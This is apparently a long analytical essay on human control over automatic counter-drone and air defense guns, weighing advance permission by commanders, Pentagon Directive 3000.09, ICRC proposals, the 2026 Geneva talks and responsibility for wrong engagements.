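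Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent isn't encouraging. Researchers have found ample evidence that advance care directives do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations cover all the possibilities. She replies that a machine can be restricted to a few functions for which planning may work. Defending one base with a fixed gun suits advance planning better than most military tasks, since the gun covers known ground and performs one task.

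In Carey's scheme, the commander divides a map of the area into cells, classifies the risk in each and limits how much a machine may do there during a stated period. Each system has a certified rating for each of its programs, which are the instructions that define its targets, rules and level of autonomy. In a cell without civilians or friendly forces, a system with the right rating could engage a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher rating or a person's direct control.

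The crew loads the map before launch, and the system changes its program when it crosses a boundary or reaches a set time, so it needs no radio link to follow the commander's order. Carey compares the map's cells to kill boxes, blocks of territory that commanders already open and close to fire at stated times. Every boundary would have an author, a time stamp and an expiry time. After a wrong engagement, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly and whether the system should have been certified.

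Carey is writing about attack drones, which fly from cell to cell. A gun at an air base stays where it is while its targets cross the cells, so its crew would need a map of the surrounding airspace and of the ground beneath it, where wreckage and stray rounds fall. Carey admits that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and keeping the classifications correct as the battle moves. He would welcome maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do, as long as people still make the decisions. But a tired officer at headquarters might approve an AI-drafted map in ten seconds, and Carey criticizes operators for the same kind of quick approval at their screens.

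### The American standard and its exemption

American policy comes close to this view without fully adopting it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the standard covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's earlier decision can count toward meeting it.

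According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The U.S. government has explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that there is no agreed formal definition. Advance permission can easily meet such a flexible standard, so meeting it is weak evidence that anyone had real control.

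Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose its own targets and fire on them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a model of aircraft is not.

These definitions separate practices that can look alike during a raid. An operator who approves fire on one formation of five drones is using a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander who lets an automatic gun fire on any drone in a zone for half an hour is using an autonomous one, because "any drone" is a class of target. A soldier who aims a machine gun under the same weapons-free order selects each target personally, so the gun is not autonomous.

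The Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before it enters service. It exempts certain defensive systems, including those meant to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" and, under slightly different conditions, those that protect uncrewed vehicles.

| Condition | Defending installations and crewed platforms | Defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
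|---|---|---|
| What the weapon may target | Materiel | Materiel |
| What it may defend | Installations with personnel, and platforms with people on board | Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations |
| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation attacks | No such condition |
| Who supervises | An operator who can stop engagements | An operator who can stop engagements |

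Materiel is the military term for equipment, which clearly includes uncrewed drones. The air base in the earlier example is an installation with personnel, so its automatic gun would fit the exemption, but a gun protecting an unstaffed electricity substation apparently would not. The exemption includes networked defense, so the weapon can be away from the site it defends.

The supervisor must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. The Pentagon sets no minimum time for intervening and no maximum number of weapons per operator. Experiments and past incidents are the evidence on whether people can intervene in time.

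The exemption is only from the senior review. An exempt system must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and allow appropriate human judgment. Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Officials must also document why the system qualifies, and commanders in the field may not use it outside the listed conditions without specific approval.

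The supervision requirement counts against the view that the commander's order is sufficient. For saturation attacks, the Pentagon dropped an extra layer of approval in Washington but still requires a person who can stop the weapon. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the Pentagon does not prohibit autonomous weapons without such a person. But a new lethal weapon of that kind would need senior review, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it for an urgent military need. Since late 2025, the law has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

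### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

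News and web searches in early December 2026 found no revised directive, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. It is unclear whether the exemption will change. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publicity. It must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, but they might not publish the notice. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon wants its new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin work by October 2027, but did not mention a new directive.

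The memorandum could push the revision in either direction. The White House wants faster adoption of AI and fewer "unnecessary barriers", which might favor a wider exemption. But it also wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That resembles the supervision the exemption already requires. The memorandum doesn't mention the exemption.

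CSIS wants the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the munition that hits them. Under that definition, if one program assigned incoming drones to guns and interceptors across a whole region, the Pentagon would have to ask whether the program was operator-supervised and whether it was still providing local defense. The broader definition would also fit the idea of distributed control, since the commander's order takes effect in the software.

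Congress may add its own wording on human control. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defense bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Supporters of advance permission could argue that a commander who writes the order retains that authority.

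### When the facts change

Suppose that at 22:00 a commander permits an automatic gun to fire until 23:00 on any small drone over a valley. The staff has checked that no friendly drones will be there and that the village in the valley is empty. At 22:20 a neighboring unit, whose radio has failed, sends a drone into the valley to look for a missing patrol. Families are also walking back to the village, into the area where wreckage would fall if the gun fired. The commander decided carefully at 22:00 and would not give the same permission now, but it lasts another 40 minutes.

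Just Security describes a similar problem with attack drones. A brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area, it is arguably no longer connected to the human judgment behind the attack. The connection is even looser for the gun in the valley, because the commander approved a class of target and never had a particular group in mind.

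Having an operator approve each shot might not save the friendly drone either. It has no transponder and looks like the others, so an operator with a few seconds per track would probably approve shooting it down. The operator may also not be able to see the road to the village.

Supporters of advance permission also reply that a well-made order includes the conditions for its own suspension. One such safeguard is a trigger like the one in the base commander's plan, which a single stray drone on a quiet night could not set off. But this kind of trigger establishes only that a raid is under way, so it would not protect a friendly drone that flew into the valley during one.

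An expiry time limits how old the commander's information can get. Suppose the order depends on five independent facts, and each has a 2 percent chance of becoming false in any ten minutes. The chance that all five are still true after t minutes is

P = 0.98^(t/2)

which is 82 percent after 20 minutes and 55 percent after an hour. A commander who wanted to keep it at 90 percent would have to check the facts again about every ten minutes. The 2 percent is invented, and real facts can fail together, as when one broken radio link hides several changes. Still, the calculation shows why a permission for ten minutes is much safer than one for an hour. Renewing it every ten minutes means six decisions an hour, while approving each shot against a single wave of forty drones means forty.

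Under Carey's proposal, a system switches to its most restrictive mode when its designation expires, and stays there until someone loads a new designation. This is safe for the families on the road but may be dangerous for the base, because if permission lapses in the middle of a raid, the crew must go back to asking for each shot. Commanders who fear this will be tempted to write longer permissions.

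The last safeguard is a requirement to stop or ask again. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Devitt similarly wants the system to compare what its sensors detect with the conditions recorded in its directive.

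A machine can do this only for conditions that it measures. The gun in the valley can stop at 23:00 or at the edge of its zone. It cannot detect that the village is filling up unless someone gives it a suitable sensor and a rule about people on the road. The commander's staff would have to arrange a check on each fact behind the order, such as an observer above the village or a liaison officer with the neighboring unit. Those people would also need a working link to someone who can switch off the gun. Otherwise it will keep firing under the 22:00 order until 23:00.

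## The case that advance permission needs strict limits and a live supervisor

Supporters of a middle view accept that an order given beforehand can amount to human control. But they want limits tight enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon will do, and a person who can still stop it. These requirements go beyond what the order for the valley contained.

### Judging every possible shot beforehand

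The fullest legal argument for this view is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The law of war requires the people who plan an attack to tell military targets from civilian ones, weigh civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. An officer who switches on an automatic gun does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the officer must make these judgments before activation, for every shot the gun might fire in the area and period it covers. The officer must also allow for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. If the commander in the valley knew that the villagers had left only for the day, their return was foreseeable.

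The ICRC compares weapons that fire automatically to landmines. Several treaty rules that normally govern attacks apply to soldiers from the moment they lay a mine, and the ICRC likewise treats each automatic engagement as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. A gun that protects a base is not exempt, because the treaty definition of an attack covers violence "whether in offence or in defence".

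Nobody can think through thousands of possible shots, so the ICRC wants to reduce the possibilities to a number that a commander can consider. It has asked governments to adopt a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, by the duration, area and scale of the operation, and by setting, allowing their use only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. It would also require effective supervision and the means to intervene and shut the weapon off in time.

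These limits would still allow automatic air defense guns. The ICRC notes that armed forces already use most autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, in places without civilians, and almost always under a supervisor who can cancel an attack. It concludes from this that armed forces can work within limits, though it does not think current practice answers every concern.

One proposed limit is hard to apply to drones. The ICRC would allow autonomous fire only at objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships, because their legal status is unlikely to change between activation and the shot. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A Shahed is military by nature on any ordinary reading. A commercial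 quadcopter is more like the bus, since the same model may drop a grenade one day and film a flooded street the next. An automatic gun cleared to fire at any small drone would probably break this limit, while one set to fire only at large attack drones could meet it.

The condition about civilians is harder to meet, because many of the drones in Ukraine fly toward cities. A gun defending an apartment block fires over the people who live there. Read strictly, the ICRC's condition would rule out automatic fire where defenders most want it. They could still go back to approving each target, because a gun that fires only with a person's approval falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. But a drone they did not get to in time would also come down on civilians.

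### Limits on the weapon, the setting and the crew

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out three kinds of practical measures. Some restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets and how long and over what area it may operate, and by requiring a way to shut it down. Others restrict the setting, for example by keeping the weapon away from populated places or by using barriers and warnings to keep people out. The rest concern the crew, who must be able to supervise the weapon and step in. Under this scheme the mix depends on circumstances, so a commander can partly make up for weak measures of one kind with stricter measures of another.

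A simple calculation shows how the limits work together. Let r be the number of harmless aircraft per hour that enter the zone and fit the gun's settings, T the length of the permission in hours, and s the share of wrong engagements that the supervisor stops. The expected number of harmless aircraft that the gun fires on is

W = r × T × (1 − s)

Limits on targets, area and setting all reduce r. The time limit reduces T and supervision raises s, but a short permission and an alert supervisor do not make up for a badly chosen place. In an invented example, one harmless aircraft enters a zone at sea every 50 hours, and two an hour enter a zone beside an airport. Without a supervisor, a half-hour permission gives W = 0.01 at sea and W = 1 at the airport. The airport's commander would have to cut the permission to 18 seconds to match the zone at sea. A supervisor who stopped nine out of ten wrong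 engagements would reduce the airport's figure to 0.1, still ten times the unsupervised figure at sea.

### Tracking and tracing

The calculation covers likely mistakes, but not whether the people involved were in control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two tests for that in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and they have made that process their own.

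To pass the tracking test, a system, including its people as well as the gun, must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. One way to apply the test is to change a fact that would matter to a conscientious commander and see whether the outcome changes too. If a rescue helicopter enters the zone, for example, the commander has a reason not to fire. The system passes if the gun then holds fire, whether because its settings exclude the helicopter or because someone switches it off.

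The tracing test requires that at least one person who designed or used the system understood what it could do and what its effects might be, and recognized that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. An officer's signature is not enough if the officer thought the gun could recognize a helicopter when it could only measure speed and size.

Neither test requires a person to approve each shot, and a person who does so can still fail both. American diplomats in Geneva have similarly said that an operator who only presses a button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. The middle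 view requires both, since the limits and testing justify the trust and the supervisor can override the machine.

### Half an hour at sea, and every day beside a runway

Two hypothetical orders both read "weapons free against drones" but differ widely when judged by the limits and tests. In the first, a warship expects attack drones from the north and opens a zone over open water for 30 minutes. In the second, an army has placed a gun beside an airport that drones have hit several times, and a standing order keeps a low strip of air along the fence weapons-free until further notice. The ship's gun and the airport gun are both in automatic mode.

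| Limit | Warship's zone | Airport's zone |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Few harmless aircraft fit the settings | Police, inspection and hobby drones fit them too |
| Area | Water that no scheduled flight crosses | A narrow strip close to the approach path |
| Duration | 30 minutes | No end |
| Scale | 20 engagements, then the crew asks again | No limit |
| Setting | No one below except crews on ships that radar can see | Passengers, staff and a public road |
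| Supervision | One sailor with no other task | A guard who also watches the gate |

The warship's order can pass the tracking test because the commander wants to shoot only attack drones, and for those 30 minutes almost everything that fits the settings is one. The sailor has to catch the exceptions. If a fishing boat launches a drone to look for fish, the gun cannot distinguish it from an attack drone, but the sailor can stop the gun if the ship has a camera on the track or the boat calls on the radio. Without either, the sailor would be present but would have no new information to act on.

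The gun beside the airport responds to the same measurements whether the object is an attack drone or a contractor's drone inspecting the runway lights. The reasons against firing change many times a day, and the guard never learns of most of them. The order therefore fails the tracking test even in a month when the gun hits no wrong targets.

The tracing test can give a different result from the tracking test. An officer who studied the gun and the airport carefully before signing the standing order would pass the tracing test that day. Six months later, the officer may have a new post, the manufacturer may have updated the software, and a delivery company may have started flying next door. Perhaps nobody on duty then understands what the unchanged order permits. At sea, a captain who opened the zone without knowing what the gun could recognize would fail the tracing test, even if every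 shot hit an attacker.

The airport's commander could keep the gun and still bring the order closer to passing. The gun could stay in manual under weapons tight by default, and a named duty officer could declare ten minutes of weapons free once radar showed a raid and the control tower confirmed that the strip was clear. An officer could also renew the underlying plan every month, and would have to learn what had changed to do so.

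The tests have a weakness as rules because they set no threshold for how many relevant facts a system must respond to, or how well the officer must understand the system. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about the warship. The limits in the table are cruder, but an inspector can check them from the order itself.

### What governments have agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed such limits for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group began negotiating a longer text in 2024.

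The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, contains the most detailed limits. Under it, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out by itself, keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can shut itself down. A gun with a timer and no supervisor could satisfy that wording, so the draft came closer to the ICRC's position on limits than on live supervision.

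By August 2026 negotiators had removed the restriction to targets that are military by nature, and the ICRC asked them to restore it. The group adopted its final report early in September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. At a meeting the following week, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report required control and human judgment and specified how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The December draft is therefore an unreliable guide to the limits that states finally accepted.

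According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained how the group understood the definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon meets the definition if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects to engage, but not if it engages a specific group of targets that people have picked out, such as one particular formation. The Pentagon's directive draws nearly the same line, and an automatic gun at weapons free would count as autonomous under both.

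In den Bosch added that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. A gun built for defense is therefore not exempt. Taken literally, his account may even cover a Phalanx whose operator approves each shot. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person authorized beforehand, which is a fair description of advance permission. Turkey also denied that the text requires constant direct human control.

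Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though it did not reflect all the group's progress. The convention's review conference considered whether to start negotiations when it met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Løvold (2026), who writes for an organization that favors binding rules, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By his account, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by the final morning. The conference settled on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*,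 also reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate for binding rules.

Any one state can block consensus, so this forum is unlikely to produce binding limits on area, time or supervision soon. Russia had already told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The conference leaves the law that binds air defense commanders unchanged, and the ICRC's reading of that law remains one respected interpretation.

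### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and all time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI wants the minimum to prevent rubber-stamping and to make human approval the default, with fully autonomous fire an exception for particular missions.

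Much counter-drone fire would fall outside the rule because soldiers aim many of the guns themselves. Shooting down a drone may also not count as "lethal" because it has no crew, although its wreckage can kill. Whether the rule covers automatic guns depends on whether the exclusion applies to the type of system or to the moment of engagement. ARI's wording refers to systems. On that reading, the exclusion covers most automatic counter-drone fire, because nearly every such gun is a defensive system meant for targets that leave little time to respond.

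An exclusion based on the circumstances of each attack would cover much less. In the earlier base case, one operator had time to spend five seconds on each of 36 drones. At that rate, the largest wave in the Saudi reports would have taken 90 seconds. But a drone that comes over a ridge 1.2 kilometers away and must be hit before it is 1 kilometer away leaves the operator only four seconds.

The rule could also fail by being too easy to satisfy. If the gun announces each engagement and waits five seconds for a veto, a drone at 50 meters per second covers only 250 meters in that time, so the delay weakens the defense little. But if ten announcements appear together, the operator has half a second for each. The law would need to guarantee five seconds of a person's attention for each engagement, which is harder to write and to inspect than a five-second delay.

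ARI itself gives a reason to draw the exclusion narrowly. It describes Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as rule-based systems whose behavior engineers can trace, and warns that newer weapons, which learn to recognize targets from examples, can misidentify them with high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. An exclusion based on defensive purpose would cover both kinds. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons makes no exception for defensive weapons.

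### The Senate's version

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the annual defense bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what it requires. Autonomous weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, and have fail-safes that let a person take manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

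The automatic gun at the air base could probably meet the conditions for supervision and manual control, since its operator can watch the screen and take it out of automatic mode. The records would help investigators with tracing, because they could compare what the gun selected with what the officer expected. But the provisions Liang describes include no limit on area or duration, and a weapon that allows supervision can still run while the guard is at the gate, so the standing order beside the airport might comply as well.

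NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what appropriate human judgment would look like. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang expected the Senate's text to face an uncertain path to final passage.

### A raid that lasts all night

An air defender might object that these limits suit only a short, orderly raid. Russia launched more than half of its March barrage within nine hours. Covering that period at one site with 30-minute permissions would take 18 orders. If checking the facts behind each order took five minutes, a duty officer responsible for ten sites would have 15 hours of checks to do in nine hours. A cap of 20 engagements could stop the gun from firing at the twenty-first drone, and an attacker who learned when permissions expired could attack in the gaps between them.

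Defenders of strict limits can answer most of these objections with better planning. A second officer could share the work of renewing permissions, and the staff can issue each permission before the last one ends so that there is no gap to exploit. When the crew reaches the cap, it can be required to call for a fresh decision while the gun keeps operating for another minute. When a permission does lapse, the crew goes back to approving each shot individually and keeps its right of self-defense.

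Supporters of strict limits can also question how often one site faces an attack that is both long and dense. An attacker would have to send more than 2,160 drones against a single site to outpace, for nine hours, one operator who takes 15 seconds per approval. That is well above the largest barrage that either Russia or Ukraine has reported for a whole country. A long raid is more likely to bring short, dense waves separated by lulls. Short permissions suit that pattern, and the lulls give staff time to check whether the village is still empty.

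The plan fails if the site loses contact with its headquarters during a dense wave. The crew can still fire if it has engagement authority, but once the permission expires it must approve each shot itself. In the base case, one operator would then clear 12 of 40 drones, and 28 would get through. A commander could prepare for this by writing into the permission a single extension of perhaps 20 minutes that takes effect only if the radio fails during a red warning. For those 20 minutes, the gun would fire on information that nobody outside the site could correct. A commander who refuses the extension accepts that the time limit may let through drones the gun could have stopped.

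## The case that advance permission leaves human control in name only

Supporters of the two views described so far believe that someone controls an automatic gun, either the commander who signs the order or the supervisor who watches the screen. Other writers doubt this, arguing that armed forces have gradually automated air defense to the point where the people nominally in control of the weapon exercise little control over it.

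Political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts make the fullest case that advance permission leaves human control in name only in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), published with Drone Wars UK, a group critical of military drones. They hyphenate "Meaning-less" to make two claims, that operators cannot deliberate about a target because the systems are too fast and complex, and that governments have come to expect less of human control over the decades.

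### Twenty-eight systems and five shootdowns

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons for last-ditch defense, such as Phalanx, another 11 cover a wider area, such as Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, and six defend against ballistic missiles. The catalogue draws on what manufacturers, defense ministries, think tanks and the press have published about each system's automatic functions and upgrades. Where they could, Bode and Watts also recorded each system's reaction time and how many targets it handles at once.

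They then studied five cases in which air defenses shot down the wrong aircraft, because much more is known about what operators do when something has gone wrong. Three were airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 over Tehran in 2020. The other two were the allied jets that Patriot batteries hit in 2003.

Bode and Watts start their argument with speed. Designers automated air defense because missiles arrived faster than people could respond, and later upgrades automated more of the tracking, identifying and ranking of targets. Operators who used to control the weapon now monitor it. They may have little to do for hours and then have to judge within seconds whether the machine is right, without having followed how it reached its answer. Bode and Watts call such roles "minimal but impossibly complex". Many of the short-range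 systems in their catalogue can go from detection to firing in about six seconds. At that pace, they argue, an operator who must approve a shot is hardly better placed than one who can only veto it.

The catalogue is the weaker part of the evidence. Bode and Watts acknowledge that many capabilities are secret, that manufacturers may exaggerate or play down automation, and that outsiders rarely know the rules of engagement crews follow. Six seconds is also the machine's fastest reaction time, and a crew facing one slow drone may have minutes to study it. One entry, on the French Crotale system, even supports the opposite view. Its manufacturer, Thales, says the system's infrared camera lets an operator tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, which radar does not.

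The five shootdowns show how control can fail but not how often, since Bode and Watts picked them because they were failures. They do not all involve automatic fire either. Bode and Watts think the crew in Tehran was probably in manual mode, they cannot establish how much automation the crew in Ukraine used, and in 1988 the American sailors misread information that their system displayed correctly. The cases are therefore at least as much evidence against relying on a person's hurried approval as against relying on an automatic gun. They give little support to the idea that approving each shot separately would be enough to restore human control.

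Bode has since given the problem a name, "nominal human control", that covers both arrangements. Her notes for a United Nations meeting, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (Bode, 2026), describe it as a situation in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. She reads the Geneva text's measures on human judgment as an attempt to prevent this. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar (2026), a legal scholar writing about software that suggests targets, likewise questions whether merely having a person authorize an attack is much of a safeguard.

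### Testing a declared zone

Bode and Watts consider control meaningful only if the operator understands how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, knows enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice and stop the attack. They do not discuss weapons-free zones, but their conditions apply to the moment in the air base example when the ambulance helicopter flew into the western half of the zone.

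| Condition | Operator of the automatic gun | Duty officer who declared the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Understands how the gun chooses | Partly, having set its speed and size limits | Only if someone has explained them |
| Knows the situation | Sees tracks on a screen | Has the flight plan and the telephone, but the helicopter is not in the plan |
| Can question the choice | For a few seconds per track | Not for each track |
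| Can stop the gun | Yes | Yes, by radio |

Neither person meets every condition. Together they come close, provided that they are talking to each other and somebody has noticed the helicopter.

The ICRC and SIPRI scheme lets strict limits on place and time partly make up for weak supervision. Bode and Watts agree that such limits matter but hold that they should not outweigh the person's part in the particular decision. This is their main disagreement with the middle view. In the last section's hypothetical airport order, they seem to be right that everyone's control is nominal, because neither the guard at the gate nor the officer who signed the standing order knows what is flying over the fence. The warship order is a harder case for them. If the sailor at the screen cannot question what the gun does, that sailor's control is nominal. But the captain who opened the zone knew almost everything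 that could enter it in half an hour and could predict what the gun would do, so it seems wrong to say that the captain controlled it in name only.

### A precedent for other weapons

Critics also worry that air defense has led governments to accept weaker human control elsewhere. Bode describes a norm as a shared, often unspoken sense of what is appropriate, which can grow out of routine without any treaty or debate. In an interview with Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, she points out that armed forces used landmines for decades before diplomats negotiated about them. She argues that air defense has followed a similar course, in which states reduced the operator's role, other states bought the systems, and hardly anyone asked whether the change was acceptable.

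British and American officials treated air defense as an exception. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering for the British defense ministry, told Parliament that people found nearly all targets themselves, except with a few defensive systems such as Phalanx. A year later the United States said that the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" did not refer to defensive systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). Accepting both statements leaves the weapons with the longest record of automatic fire out of the discussion.

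*Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) traces the pattern in two newer areas, loitering munitions and software that proposes targets. Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find something to attack. The models Bode examined for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, so the crew that launches one does not know exactly where or when it will strike. Many also appear to have a dormant ability to attack without approval. A United Nations panel reported that one model, the Turkish Kargu-2, had attacked without human supervision in Libya in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, though it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. With software that proposes targets, people keep the final say but rely on the software for part of the reasoning. Bode concludes that states now treat reduced control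 as appropriate without anyone having decided that they should.

Her cases show resemblance more clearly than influence. Armies may automate attack drones for other reasons, such as jamming and a shortage of pilots, and might have done so without Phalanx. Better evidence of a precedent would be an official citing air defense to justify another weapon, or an exemption that grows. In 2023 the Pentagon modestly expanded its 2012 exemption from senior review to include weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, though it kept the requirement for a supervisor.

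In *The Future Battlefield Is Here*, published by the Jerusalem think tank JISS, the reserve officers Gabi Siboni and Erez Winner urge Israel to build its own attack swarms but also warn of a "normalization of the exception". In their account, armies first bring in software to help overloaded staff, then shorten the time for review, then let the system use force against predefined categories of target. Under saturation attacks, commanders may eventually prefer machines that decide faster than people. An order permitting fire on any drone in a zone belongs to the third stage.

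A government that wanted to keep its drone defenses from becoming a precedent could record why it accepted them. An order that cites a fixed site, uncrewed targets and a 30-minute period as its reasons does little to justify a munition that spends six hours searching for people to attack.

### Campaigners who accept air defense

Campaigners for a treaty are often less worried about existing defensive systems than Bode and Watts are. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Docherty (2020) said a treaty should apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by sensor. That includes Iron Dome and Phalanx, but she thought a treaty would be unlikely to restrict their use. She wrote that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings,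 target munitions rather than people, and give a person the chance to override them.

Bode and Watts single out this passage for criticism because they think the override is the part that fails. Docherty's reasons also do not cover every gun that fires at drones, since a quadcopter may carry only a camera and the air above a city is not a controlled environment. She also says that switching a weapon on is not enough for meaningful control, and she would ban weapons that have become too complex for their users to understand, for instance because they rely on machine learning. That ban might cover a drone defense gun trained on examples to recognize drones.

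Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It asks for bans on systems that target people and on those that people cannot meaningfully control, and for rules on all others, including limits on the area and duration of use. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* describes past autonomous weapons as limited in type, duration, area and environment, which suggests that the group is mainly concerned with weapons that exceed those limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, argue against one strict rule for all weapons. They suggest that milder control might be enough for some systems that defend against rockets and missiles.

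Governments that want a treaty have mostly agreed on the general principle. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 120 states supported binding rules by April 2025, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 backed a joint statement for meaningful human control that September. Neither figure shows how many of them would restrict a gun defending an air base. Some of these governments probably want such guns themselves as drones reach more countries.

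### Who answers for a wrong shot

Suppose that at 23:33 the call to hold fire had come three seconds late and the automatic gun had shot down the ambulance helicopter. Two well-known arguments differ on what would go wrong next.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes. He could find no one to hold responsible for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers could not predict what it would choose, its commander's orders would not determine the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Docherty makes a similar legal argument, calling it difficult and "arguably unjust" to hold a person liable for a system beyond that person's control.

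The gun at the air base does not fit Sparrow's case well, because it followed its settings. The operator chose speed limits that a helicopter could meet, the duty officer declared the zone, the base commander wrote the plan, and someone left the flight out of it. Sparrow himself accepts that an officer can answer for a weapon that is merely unreliable, as with artillery shells that land off target. The blame here is scattered rather than missing, which is also a problem. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, notes that the law of war holds the commander who authorizes deployment accountable, although holding one commander accountable does not capture responsibility spread over so many people. A gun with a learned recognizer comes closer to Sparrow's gap, because if it mistook the helicopter for a drone for reasons nobody could have foreseen, each person in the chain would have a fair excuse.

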